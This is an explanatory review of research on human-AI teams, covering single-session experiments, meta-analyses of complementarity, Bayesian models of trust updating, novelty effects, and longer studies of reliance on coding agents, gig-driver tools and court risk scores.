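# Short single-session studies and long-term adaptation in human-AI teams

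## What a one-hour human-AI experiment measures

A human-AI team is a person who does a task with the help of an AI system, usually with the person making the final decision. Examples include a radiologist who reads a scan next to a program's suggested diagnosis and a programmer who edits code that a language model wrote. Researchers in computer science, psychology and medicine have run hundreds of experiments to test whether these teams outperform people working alone and AI working alone. Most of these experiments are single-session studies, in which each participant uses the AI once, usually for 20 minutes to two hours.

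People who use an AI at work do so for months or years. Over that time they may grow to trust it more or less, check its output less carefully, learn where it tends to fail, or lose some skill through lack of practice. A one-hour laboratory experiment captures only the start of these changes. How well its results describe the team later depends on what it measures.

### The anatomy of a session

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran a fairly typical experiment on an unusually large scale, with 1,626 participants. They recruited crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks through an online marketplace. The tasks needed little training. Workers judged whether a beer or book review was positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. In a pilot study, each worker judged 50 beer reviews with advice from a simple text classifier.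 Fifty workers saw only the classifier's answer and its confidence. Two other groups of fifty also saw highlighted words that explained the answer.

A one-hour session usually opens with instructions and perhaps a short tutorial. The participant then works through 20 to 50 cases with the AI's advice on each. Some studies ask for the participant's answer before showing the advice and then allow a revision (a sequential design), while others show the advice from the start (a concurrent design). A questionnaire about trust or effort often follows. The researchers average each participant's score over all the cases, then average over participants to get one number per condition.

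*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) checked how common this pattern is in the 74 papers behind the field's best-known meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, in *Nature Human Behaviour*). The typical study had one session, no practice cases and 30 decisions (the median), and it never told participants whether their answers were right. Every result came from a laboratory or online setting. Participants also tend to be new to the work. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and found that 20 used novices.

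Researchers accept this artificiality for good reasons. They can assign participants to conditions at random, so a difference between groups that is larger than sampling error must come from the difference in conditions. They can also hold the AI fixed, whereas a company may replace the model behind a product several times a year. And they know the correct answer to every case, which they need in order to tell whether a participant was right to follow the AI. In a hospital or a court, the correct answer may not be known until later, if ever.

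Bansal and colleagues used that control to pick cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the workers, which left room for each to correct the other. The teams were more accurate than either the workers or the AI alone. But adding explanations to the AI's confidence score did not improve team accuracy further, because the explanations made workers more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. A finding that precise would be very hard to get from an ordinary workplace.

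### Reliance, augmentation and complementarity

Trust is an attitude, and researchers mostly measure it by asking people about it. Reliance is how a person acts on the AI's output, by accepting, weighing or rejecting it. Raees and Papangelis point out that trust and reliance can differ, since a person may have to use a system they distrust.

This invented example puts a number on each of the main terms. A reader decides whether each of 100 scans shows a tumour. She writes down her own answer, sees the AI's, and then gives a final one. Her first answers are right on 70 scans, and the AI's are right on 80. When the two agree, she keeps her answer.

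| Who was right before the advice | Scans | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| Only the AI | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| Only the reader | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Neither | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 77 | 23 |

The reader and the AI disagree on 34 scans, and she switches to the AI's answer on 21 of them, so her reliance rate is 62% of disagreements. This figure alone doesn't show whether she was wise to switch.

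Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong. The AI is wrong on 20 scans, and the reader's final answer matches its mistake on 15 of them, or 75%. She would have been wrong on eight of those 15 without the AI, so it caused only seven of the errors. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) use the word more broadly. They sort every decision into one of eight patterns according to whether the person, the AI and the final answer were right. In their scheme, those seven errors are "detrimental over-reliance", while the 14 scans on which the reader was wrong and the AI corrected her are "beneficial over-reliance".

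Underreliance is rejecting the AI's answer when it is right and the person is wrong. The reader does this on 8 of the 22 scans where the AI could have corrected her mistake, or 36%.

Augmentation is how much better the person performs with the AI than without it. Here it is 77 minus 70, a gain of 7 points. Complementarity, which many papers call synergy, is how much better the team performs than the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is better. Here the AI alone is better, so complementarity is 77 minus 80, a loss of 3 points. The AI helped the reader, but the hospital would have made fewer mistakes by using the AI alone.

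The table also shows where the two figures come from. Compared with working alone, the reader gained 14 answers by accepting good advice and lost 7 by accepting bad advice. Compared with the AI alone, the team gained 5 answers because she caught the AI's errors and lost 8 because she overruled it when it was right. If she had always known whether to trust the AI's answer or her own, she would have scored 92. Campagner and colleagues prove more generally that whether a team achieves complementarity depends on how well each side corrects the other's errors, and that overall accuracy does not determine it.

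Real experiments produce both outcomes, sometimes with the same design. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, so augmentation was 14 points and complementarity was minus 4. When identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, better than the AI, and the team scored 90%, so complementarity was 9 points.

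### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They kept 74 of 5,126 papers, for a total of 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. They put accuracy, error and quality on one scale using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores among participants, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

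On average, human-AI teams did considerably better than people working alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). The first figure may be somewhat too high, since the authors found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people. They found no such signs for the second.

Results varied widely around the averages. Teams performed well below the AI alone when the AI was stronger than people (g = −0.54), but they beat both when people were stronger (g = 0.46). The paper's proposed explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. Teams showed losses on tasks that involved choosing among options or giving a number (g = −0.27). They showed a gain on tasks that involved creating something, but it was too uncertain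 to distinguish from zero (g = 0.19, from only 34 comparisons).

These results do not show whether session length matters, because Vaccaro and colleagues did not code for it or for prior experience with the AI. They recorded the year of publication, the type of task, data and AI, the presence of explanations and confidence scores, and several other features. The closest of these is the type of participant, which separates experts from non-experts and crowdworkers from everyone else. This category reflects expertise in the task, so a radiologist with twenty years of practice counts as an expert even if she is using the AI for the first time.

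Berger and colleagues later coded the number of sessions and found that 332 of the 370 comparisons came from single-session studies and 38 from studies with more than one session. They give no separate estimate of complementarity for the 38, so the pooled result still mostly describes people and AI systems working together for a single session.

The meta-analysis estimated the effect of telling participants the right answer after a decision, which is one way people learn when to believe an AI. Only 10 of the 74 papers included this feedback. Complementarity was g = 0.12 with feedback and g = −0.17 without it. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the interval for the difference between them just includes zero. No study varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those ten papers could explain the difference. The result is only suggestive evidence that the average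 loss partly reflects how little chance participants had to learn.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a newer analysis that covers generative AI. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the authors checked small samples of this work by hand. The latest run pools 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because few studies of generative AI test the AI by itself. Like the earlier analysis, this one does not report session length or prior experience as factors, and Vaccaro and colleagues state that their estimates do not establish longer-run effects on learning or skill retention.

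The shortfall has held up across two generations of AI and two sets of papers with little overlap, so it is a solid finding about people in their first hour or so with a system. Neither analysis was designed to test whether it holds for people in their second year.

### Performance as a function of exposure

The three scores can change with exposure, *t*, the number of cases a person has handled with the AI. *T*(*t*) is the team's performance at that point, *H*(*t*) is the person's performance alone, and *A*(*t*) is the AI's. Augmentation at *t* is *T*(*t*) − *H*(*t*), and complementarity is *T*(*t*) minus the larger of *H*(*t*) and *A*(*t*). A study with 30 cases reports the average of *T* over the first 30 values of *t*. *A* stays constant in a laboratory because the researchers froze the model.

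*H* can mean the performance of people who have never used the AI, which a control group provides, or the unaided performance of people who have been using it. The two start out equal, so the distinction hardly matters in the first hour, but they may diverge over months of use.

Four things can change these curves. One is starting trust, the opinion of AI that a participant brings to the first case, which affects *T* before she has any evidence about this system. Another is how well she checks the AI's work. Suppose the reader in the example grows comfortable with the AI and catches only 2 of its errors instead of 5. The team's score drops from 77 to 74, and complementarity falls from minus 3 to minus 6.

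Learning can have the opposite effect. If she works out which scans the AI handles badly, she might catch 9 of the 12 errors she is able to catch and wrongly overrule the AI on only 3 scans. The team would then score 86, 6 points more than the AI, without any change in the AI or in how well she reads scans alone. Practice may also improve her own reading, which raises *H* along with *T*. The last of the four is her unaided skill, which may decline if the AI does work that used to keep her in practice. That would lower *H* and could also lower *T*, because she needs that skill to notice when the AI is wrong.

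These processes run at different speeds and some have opposing effects, so the sign of complementarity after an hour does not determine its sign after a year. We would like to know the team's steady state, the level at which reliance and performance stop changing systematically while the task and the AI stay the same. Some teams may never reach one, for instance if the vendor updates the model every few months. A single-session average equals the steady state if reliance and performance stay constant from the first case onward, or if early departures from the steady state happen to cancel out.

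Researchers can check part of this within a session by plotting performance case by case, but they rarely do. Of the ten papers with feedback that Berger and colleagues identified, three looked at how participants' use of the AI changed during the session, and the rest reported averages. Even if performance stayed flat over 30 cases, slower changes would still be possible. De Jong (2026) argues more broadly in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most studies of AI-assisted decisions measure accuracy, reliance and trust immediately after exposure, so they cannot show whether an effect lasts.

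Studies outside the laboratory are even rarer. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 papers that introduced language-model systems for people to use. Only two had put the system into everyday use and studied what people did with it. One trial lasted three days and the other more than six months.

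## Novelty, initial distrust and initial overtrust in the first session

People form an opinion of an AI system before they have seen it work, which may come from using other systems, reading news about AI or hearing colleagues complain about it. Little of this concerns the system itself, so their opinion will match its accuracy only by luck. A single-session study averages the results of people who trust the system too much at first, and accept errors they could have caught, with those of people who trust it too little and reject good advice.

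A person may also use an unfamiliar tool more, or work harder with it, simply because its newness makes it interesting. This novelty effect can occur regardless of how accurate she thinks the tool is, so it needs separate evidence.

### Expectations before the first case

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured what people expect of an AI assistant and how they revise those expectations. 240 American adults, recruited online, each did ten trials of three tasks with the same simulated AI assistant: spotting grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The AI was scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer. They also rated, from 0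 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalyze the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) and report that starting expectations differed from the AI's actual accuracy by about 30 points on average. The design probably accounts for part of this gap, since few people would guess that a grammar assistant is wrong 70% of the time.

Participants' expectations also differed before they had any evidence. Each extra point on a five-point questionnaire about trust in automation was associated with a starting expectation 8.4 points higher. People who knew more about AI also started with somewhat higher expectations.

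Opinions also carried over between tasks. When a participant's estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, her estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational benchmark. This standard is strict because outside the laboratory, a system that does well on one task may well be better than average on others. But the carry-over creates a risk with general-purpose chatbots, since a user who has seen one write a good letter may expect too much of its travel plans.

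People act on these expectations. Participants who thought the AI more accurate were much more likely to let it answer. Those who were more confident in their own ability were less likely to do so, even when their opinion of the AI was the same. A newcomer can therefore rely too little on an AI because she underrates it or because she overrates herself.

### How quickly experience can correct a wrong start

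Suppose a user expects an AI to be right 95% of the time. She holds this view as firmly as if she had already watched it make 40 decisions and get 38 of them right. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then amounts to adding what she sees to those 40 imagined observations:

expected accuracy = (*S* × *p* + *c*) / (*S* + *n*)

Here *p* is her starting expectation, *S* is the number of past observations it counts for, and *c* is the number of correct answers in the *n* decisions she has seen. The AI is right 80% of the time. After 40 decisions she has seen 32 correct answers, so she expects an accuracy of (38 + 32) / 80, or 87.5%. After 400 decisions she expects (38 + 320) / 440, or 81.4%.

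The table adds a second user who starts at 65% and is just as sure of it.

| Decisions seen | Starts at 95% | Starts at 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 65.0% |
| 10 | 92.0% | 68.0% |
| 30 | 88.6% | 71.4% |
| 40 | 87.5% | 72.5% |
| 400 | 81.4% | 78.6% |

After the 30 decisions of a typical laboratory study, both users' estimates would still be more than eight points from the truth, one too high and the other too low. A user's error halves when the number of real observations equals the weight of her starting expectation. If the first user's expectation had a weight of only 4, her estimate would reach 81.4% after 40 decisions instead of 400.

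All of this depends on users learning which answers were correct, because the formula uses the number of correct answers. Few laboratory studies provide this feedback, and in many workplaces it arrives months later or not at all.

People without feedback still form an opinion of the AI. Biswas and colleagues cite work by Lu and Yin showing that, when information about performance is limited, people use rules of thumb that can cause both overreliance and underreliance. One obvious rule is to judge the AI by how often it agrees with you. The reader of scans in the earlier example agreed with the AI on 66 scans out of 100, so by this rule she would put its accuracy at 66% when it is 80%. If she saw the AI's answer before forming her own and it swayed her, they would agree more often and she might rate it too highly. More cases would make her surer without correcting either mistake, because each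 one adds more of the same misleading evidence.

### How people revise their expectations in practice

To compare participants with Bayes' rule, Biswas and colleagues needed to know how firmly each person held her starting view. Before each task, they asked what she would expect of the AI if its next answer were right and if it were wrong. The user with the 95% expectation and a weight of 40 should answer 95.1% and 92.7%. Someone less sure would give two numbers further apart. The researchers used these answers to calculate how far each participant's expectation should move after each trial.

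On average, participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have (a ratio of 0.52, or 0.47 to 0.49 with other ways of handling inconsistent answers). At that rate, the user in the example would still expect about 91% after 40 decisions.

In their reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues found that 67.3% of the time, participants did not change their estimate after seeing the outcome. When they did change it, they moved about as far as Bayes' rule requires (a ratio of 0.95). That ratio is not evidence that people learn almost perfectly whenever they pay attention, because selecting the trials on which the estimate moved also selects larger movements, which raises the ratio. An unchanged number on a slider may also hide a small change of mind, or reflect a habit of rounding or boredom after answering the same question many times. The analysis does establish that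 the average result, that people update half as much as they should, is a poor description of a typical trial.

Some participants never changed their estimates of the AI's accuracy within any of the three tasks. They saw outcomes about as surprising as everyone else did, but their estimates began and ended about 30 points from its actual accuracy. Although the correct answer was shown after every trial, the other participants were still off by about 21 points after ten trials, down from about 31.

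### Visible errors and first impressions

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Biswas and colleagues summarise it this way: a few visible errors can reduce trust by more than Bayes' rule would justify, and people then rely less on an algorithm even when it is better than the alternative.

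Under Bayes' rule, a large reaction to an error can be reasonable. For the user who expects 95% accuracy with a weight of 40, one more correct answer raises her expectation by 0.1 percentage points and one error lowers it by 2.3. If the weight were only 4, one error would lower her expectation from 95% to 76%. An unbiased user with high but uncertain expectations can therefore go from overtrust to distrust within one session. Researchers need to know how sure the person was beforehand to judge whether the drop is excessive.

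The same arithmetic predicts how the timing of an error matters. If the AI makes one error in 14 cases, the expectation of the user with a weight of 4 falls by 19 points when the error comes first, but by only about 5 points, from 98.8% to 93.3%, when it comes last. After all 14 cases she expects 93.3% either way, because under Bayes' rule the order of the cases doesn't affect the result. An early error should therefore lower her expectation more when it happens, but leave it no lower at the end than a late error would. If the difference did last, first impressions would have to carry extra weight.

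Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment in *The Trust Recovery Journey*. Their 208 participants evaluated 14 legal cases, each before and after seeing an algorithm's advice, and the algorithm made an error either early or late. Reported trust fell after both early and late errors and recovered quickly. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it recovered too. These results roughly match the arithmetic and count against the idea that one mistake by a generally good system puts people off for long. Kahr and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that good performance builds trust, which makes people more tolerant of a later error.

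Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), gives first impressions somewhat more weight. It covers several experiments, including one with four sessions over two weeks, and concludes that some early experiences anchor people's behaviour and cause temporary overreliance or underreliance. Participants also became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with a system, which Kahr notes is not always appropriate.

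Other findings on timing conflict. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, a short project summary without figures, also reports that early errors reduce trust more than later ones. Mesters expected the same result in *When the AI is wrong*, but participants who ran a simulated chemical plant with an AI assistant rated the assistant as more trustworthy after an early error than after a late one. The timing made no difference to how much they depended on it. Mesters presented the work at a student conference, so it deserves less weight than the legal experiment. Part of the disagreement may come from when researchers measure trust. If they use a questionnaire at the end of a session, participants have had time to regain trust after an early error, but a late error is still recent.

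Algorithm aversion, in which people overreact to errors, is harder to reconcile with the belief-updating experiment, in which participants mostly underreacted to all outcomes. The data do contain a hint of aversion, since participants were slightly more likely to change their estimate after an error than after an equally surprising correct answer. But the two lines of work also measure different things, use of the AI in the first and opinion of it in the second, and use can fall sharply after a small change in opinion. For example, a person who puts the AI's accuracy at 80% and her own at 78% has reason to stop using it once her estimate of the AI drops by three points.

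### Conditions for overtrust and distrust

Short experiments, including the one by Bansal and colleagues, have produced much evidence of overtrust. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) tested whether people become more careful when a decision matters more. Participants tended to follow the AI even when it was wrong, and those with more at stake seemed to do so slightly more, although the difference was not statistically significant. Participants who took longer over a decision stuck to their own correct answers more often, but also rejected more good advice. Slowing down seems to have made them more sceptical in general but no better at telling good advice from bad.

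People are most likely to overtrust an AI on tasks where they can't check its answer and have little confidence in their own, such as detecting deepfakes (images or videos faked with AI). *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* found that participants agreed with an AI detector more when they trusted it more, and that their trust shifted with how capable they expected it to be. With general-purpose chatbots, people may also carry over trust from tasks the chatbot does well to other tasks.

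Distrust is more likely when people feel competent at the task and can see the AI's mistakes, especially early ones. Many experts are in this position, but most studies use novices, so laboratory findings may make overtrust look more typical of workplaces than it is. The division between conditions that favor distrust and those that favor overtrust is only approximate, because the studies differ in tasks, systems and measures of reliance.

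### Novelty

Novelty can affect a first session even if a person's expectations are accurate. *Not Just Novelty* (Long, Gero and Chilton, 2024) reviews earlier work in which new technology made people more focused and more tolerant of mistakes. This effect fades as the tool becomes familiar. Fitness trackers and smart speakers often lost their appeal, while some game-like learning systems kept it. People also need time to explore a new tool, so they can perform worse at first than they do later.

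Long and colleagues tested whether an AI tool stayed useful over three weeks by asking 12 computer science researchers to write ten opening posts for social media threads about technical topics, one per session. The tool, built on GPT-4, led them through seven steps from a topic to a finished post. Eleven of the 12 came to feel that they fully understood it, after an average of 4.27 sessions, or nearly an hour and a half of use. A one-hour study would have ended before most of them reached that point. Average ratings of the tool's usefulness rose from 5.47 out of 7 before that point to 6.32 after it. Ratings of the seven steps barely changed. Most of the gain came from editing the tool's prompts, which participants found more useful once they had learned what to change.

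The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The twelfth participant, a theorist whose topics suited the tool badly, never felt familiar with it. The analysis counted all ten of this person's sessions as "before", which may have lowered that average. By calendar time the rise is smaller, from an initial 5.82 to 6.03 in the second week and 6.06 in the third. Participants also rated their own experience, and there was no control group. The tool's perceived usefulness did not fall over three weeks, but because participants were paid for completing the study, the data can't show whether anyone would have kept using the tool unpaid.

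He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied people who were free to stop using the AI tool. They identified 806 open-source projects on GitHub that had adopted Cursor, a code editor in which an AI agent can change many files at once. They dated adoption from when a Cursor settings file first appeared. For each month, they compared the change in these projects with the change in 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted Cursor.

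Commits (saved sets of changes to the code) rose by 55% in the first month and 14% in the second. The paper's introduction gives the increase in lines of code added as three to five times in the first month, while its results section gives it as 281% in the second. In both sections, the gains are gone after two months. Averaged over the whole period after adoption, lines added were up 29%, and commits were up 2.6%, which is indistinguishable from zero. A one-month trial would have shown a large productivity gain that did not last. The code also became about 42% more complex by a standard measure, and this increase persisted.

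Messier code slows later work, so it could explain why the gain faded without any novelty effect, but by the paper's estimates, complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel the gain. He and colleagues therefore suggest that many developers were excited at first, tried Cursor on tasks it does well, then grew frustrated and gave up. In support, they find that output stayed higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings. However, a project can only enter that group in a month when somebody was working on it, which weakens this evidence. Developers may also have set up Cursor just as they began a burst of work, in which case part of the surge would have happened anyway.

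The study could not measure how much anyone used Cursor, so novelty remains a plausible explanation that nobody has tested directly. Its results also do not contradict those of Long and colleagues, whose participants had agreed to use a tool ten times. When people stop using a tool, they no longer appear in its usage figures, but their work still counts toward a project's output. A study that requires everyone to keep using the tool cannot detect people who would otherwise have stopped.

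## How reliance changes over weeks, months and years

The Cursor study measured output, which is only indirect evidence of how much developers used the tool. Other researchers have tracked reliance itself, or trust, over periods from a few days to several years. Reliance rose in some of their studies and fell in others, and the length of the study does not predict which.

### Days and weeks

In *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?*, Lee, Cho and colleagues ran six studies of corporate credit rating, or judging how likely a company is to repay its debts. Each study had three sessions, and participants worked with a purpose-built AI that outperformed them. As participants gained experience, their initial estimates, before they made any revisions in response to the AI, moved closer to its advice.

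This kind of drift is easy to miss because a reliance rate like the one in the scan example counts only disagreements. A participant who has picked up the AI's way of rating companies disagrees with it less often to begin with, so the AI can influence her more without any change in that rate. Because this AI was the better judge, participants probably gained from moving towards it. With a worse AI, they might have carried its errors into their own estimates.

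Lee and colleagues also found that participants whose estimates were further from the AI's revised them by more points but closed a smaller share of the gap. Suppose the AI's rating is 70 out of 100. A participant who moves from 60 to 65 has revised by 5 points and closed half the gap, while one who moves from 40 to 50 has revised by 10 points but closed only a third of it. If people start closer to the AI in each new session, this pattern alone would make their revisions smaller in points but larger as a share of the gap, so a researcher could report falling or rising reliance from the same data, depending on the measure.

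In the two-week experiment from Kahr's thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, participants planned deliveries in a task modelled on real logistics work. Kahr examined how changes in the AI's performance, the framing of the AI and the uncertainty of the task affected trust and reliance. Across the thesis's studies, trust and reliance changed in different ways, and people did not always adapt well when the AI's performance changed. An experiment in which the AI gets better or worse can't show whether reliance generally rises or falls over time, since people should rely less on an AI that has got worse. Unlike an experiment in which the AI stays the same, it can test whether people adjust their reliance when the AI's performance changes.

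In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave a decision aid to gig drivers, who carry passengers or make deliveries for apps such as Uber and DoorDash. These drivers choose their own hours, and their income depends on that choice. The tool recommended the hours in which each driver should earn most, given their availability, and estimated their earnings from what other drivers had made at those times. Fifty-one drivers in four American cities began the study, which asked them to use the tool on seven days within two weeks. After each day's driving, they rated their trust in the tool on a five-point scale and reported how much they intended to rely on it the next day.

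Trust generally rose from day to day, but almost all of the rise came on days when drivers felt they had earned less than the estimate. In the fitted model, trust on those days starts at 3.16 and rises by 0.13 points a day. On days when earnings seemed to match or beat the estimate, it starts at 3.70 and rises by only 0.01. These figures hold the actual gap between earnings and estimate at zero dollars. From the fifth day on, the model predicts higher trust on the disappointing days.

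It is hard to see why a shortfall would make anyone trust an estimate more. Drivers may have become more tolerant of errors, as Kahr's participants did, but that would explain why the lines converge better than it would explain why they cross. The crossing may be due to chance in a small sample. Only 33 of the 51 drivers completed all seven days, so the lines may also have crossed because the drivers most disappointed by the tool had stopped answering.

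Chen and colleagues counted a driver as relying on the tool if she planned to use it at least as much the next day and completed the next day's survey. This measure is closer to continued use than to following advice. In interviews, some drivers described the schedule as a reference they followed on some days and ignored on others. With trust held constant, drivers were 21 percentage points more likely to keep relying on the tool when their earnings seemed to match or beat its estimate. An extra point of trust was associated with a 3-percentage-point increase in reliance, which is indistinguishable from zero.

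In *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* (Chacon, Kausel and Reyes, 2022), 401 people made financial predictions for 18 days in two studies outside the laboratory. They received advice of varying accuracy from either a person or an algorithm. Participants used inaccurate advice less when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person. They penalised inaccurate algorithms heavily in the first days, and then their use of the advice began to settle, a pattern Chacon and colleagues describe as logarithmic.

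On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of time brings the same amount of change. Use would change as much between day 1 and day 2 as between day 9 and day 18, and half of the change over the 18 days would be complete soon after day 4. The curve never flattens completely, and extending it to day 36 would add about a quarter of the change seen by day 18. But the daily changes would soon be too small to notice, so people's use of the advice would be nearly steady after two or three weeks. That estimate applies to a simple task that people repeat every day with an advisor whose accuracy stays the same.

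### Months

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of how thousands of developers supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent, over months of ordinary work. Claude Code writes and runs code. By default, developers must approve each action before the agent takes it, but they can let it proceed without asking. Developers with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%.

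Interruptions also became more common. Developers with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops. More experienced developers interrupted it in about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that developers start by checking each step in advance, but as they gain experience they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

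The figures fit this explanation, but they don't establish that experienced users supervise the agent as closely as new users do. A developer who approves every action has a chance to stop each one, while a developer who uses auto-approval and interrupts 9% of turns lets the other 91% finish, although she may be watching them or may check the code afterwards. Many interruptions also aren't corrections. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the developer already had enough help to continue alone.

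How much individual developers changed is also uncertain. The auto-approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published its results on 18 February 2026. To reach 750 sessions in those five months, a developer had to start about five a day. The high end of the curve therefore describes very heavy users, some of whom may have preferred auto-approval from the beginning. Anthropic adds that some of the rise may come from users changing the default setting to suit their preferences as they learn the product.

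The agent was changing too. Among Anthropic's own staff, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Less supervision may be a sensible response to an agent that fails less often, but better models probably do not explain the whole change. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. If new models alone had caused this growth, the longest turns should have jumped in length with each release, but they lengthened smoothly. Anthropic suggests growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product as other causes.

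The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a German research institute, surveyed a panel of Americans about their favourite chatbot six times, about two months apart, from late 2024 to mid-2025. Ehrhardt's conference abstract, *From Creepiness to Delegation*, reports 1,007 participants in the first wave and 434 in the last. In *Handing over the Pen?*, Luther and Kimmerle explain that the project measured willingness to delegate writing by asking participants how much AI assistance they would want, on a four-point scale, for eight personal and professional writing tasks. In the first wave, people who found AI more trustworthy and more humanlike were more willing to delegate writing.

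The result over time comes from a summary by WRKdefined, a podcast network, of a six-wave, ten-month study of over 1,000 Americans that is almost certainly this panel. Over the ten months, people became less willing to delegate tasks and disclose information to AI. Their willingness fell markedly for personal tasks but stayed fairly stable for professional writing. The summary doesn't give the size of the decline. WRKdefined attributes the decline to calibration, meaning that people adjusted their reliance to what AI does well. A survey of willingness can't establish this by itself, because it doesn't test whether the AI would have done the tasks well.

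The panel may also have become less willing to delegate because public opinion changed, regardless of participants' own experience. The little evidence available counts against this explanation. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. By that measure, trust rose between 2024 and 2025, while the panel's willingness to delegate fell. However, trust in businesses is only loosely related to whether someone wants a chatbot to write a personal letter.

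### Years

The longest records of reliance come from American courts, where some judges see a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or, before trial, to miss a court date. These risk scores are far simpler than current AI systems, but judges have had them for years, and courts record the judges' decisions.

A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) analysed more than a million Kentucky criminal cases. After the law, judges significantly changed how they set bail, but the number of people released before trial rose only slightly. The changes then eroded as judges returned to their old habits. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of this effect had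 disappeared by the beginning of 2016. An evaluation that stopped after those first months would have found an effect more than twice as large as the one that remained in early 2016.

Bail decisions can change for many reasons over five years, so these figures alone don't prove that judges paid less attention to the scores. Ashley Spalding, research director at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, supported that explanation when she told The Intercept that judges were overriding the tool's findings. It is less clear whether the return to old habits did harm. Missed court dates and pretrial crime had increased along with releases, so the policy had drawbacks as well as benefits.

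In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found a similar decline in reliance in Virginia, where judges see a risk score when they sentence people for felonies. At first, the scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. Over time, judges appeared to use the scores less. In the later published version, which has the same title, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that judges systematically departed from the recommendations, which suggests that judges' aims differed from those of the tool's designers.

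*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) reports interviews with expert logistics planners who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some of them since its introduction. They had come to trust the system even though they could list its faults. Inconsistent behaviour and frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted this trust by making it harder to understand and control. The planners also overrode decisions that were correct, to protect their colleagues' well-being.

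Interviews are more useful for learning why people override a system than for measuring how their trust developed, because people have to recall what they thought years ago. A planner who trusts the system today may remember her early doubts as stronger or weaker than they were.

### What makes reliance rise or fall

Grouping the studies by the direction of change makes the differences between settings easier to see.

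| Direction | Study | Period | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Lee and colleagues | Three sessions | Closeness of initial estimates to the AI's advice |
| Up | Chen and colleagues | Seven days of use | Reported trust |
| Up | Anthropic | Up to five months | Use of auto-approval |
| Up | *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* | Several years | Trust, as recalled in interviews |
| Down, then settling | Chacon and colleagues | 18 days | Use of an inaccurate algorithm's advice |
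| Down | WRKdefined | Ten months | Willingness to delegate |
| Down | *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* | About five years | Effect of the risk score on bail |
| Down | Stevenson and Doleac | Years | Use of the risk score in sentencing |

Ordinary learning explains part of the pattern. People came to rely more on the credit-rating AI, which was better than they were, and less on the inaccurate algorithm, as Bayes' rule predicts. Learning explains less about the courts, because a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never finds out whether he would have committed a crime if released.

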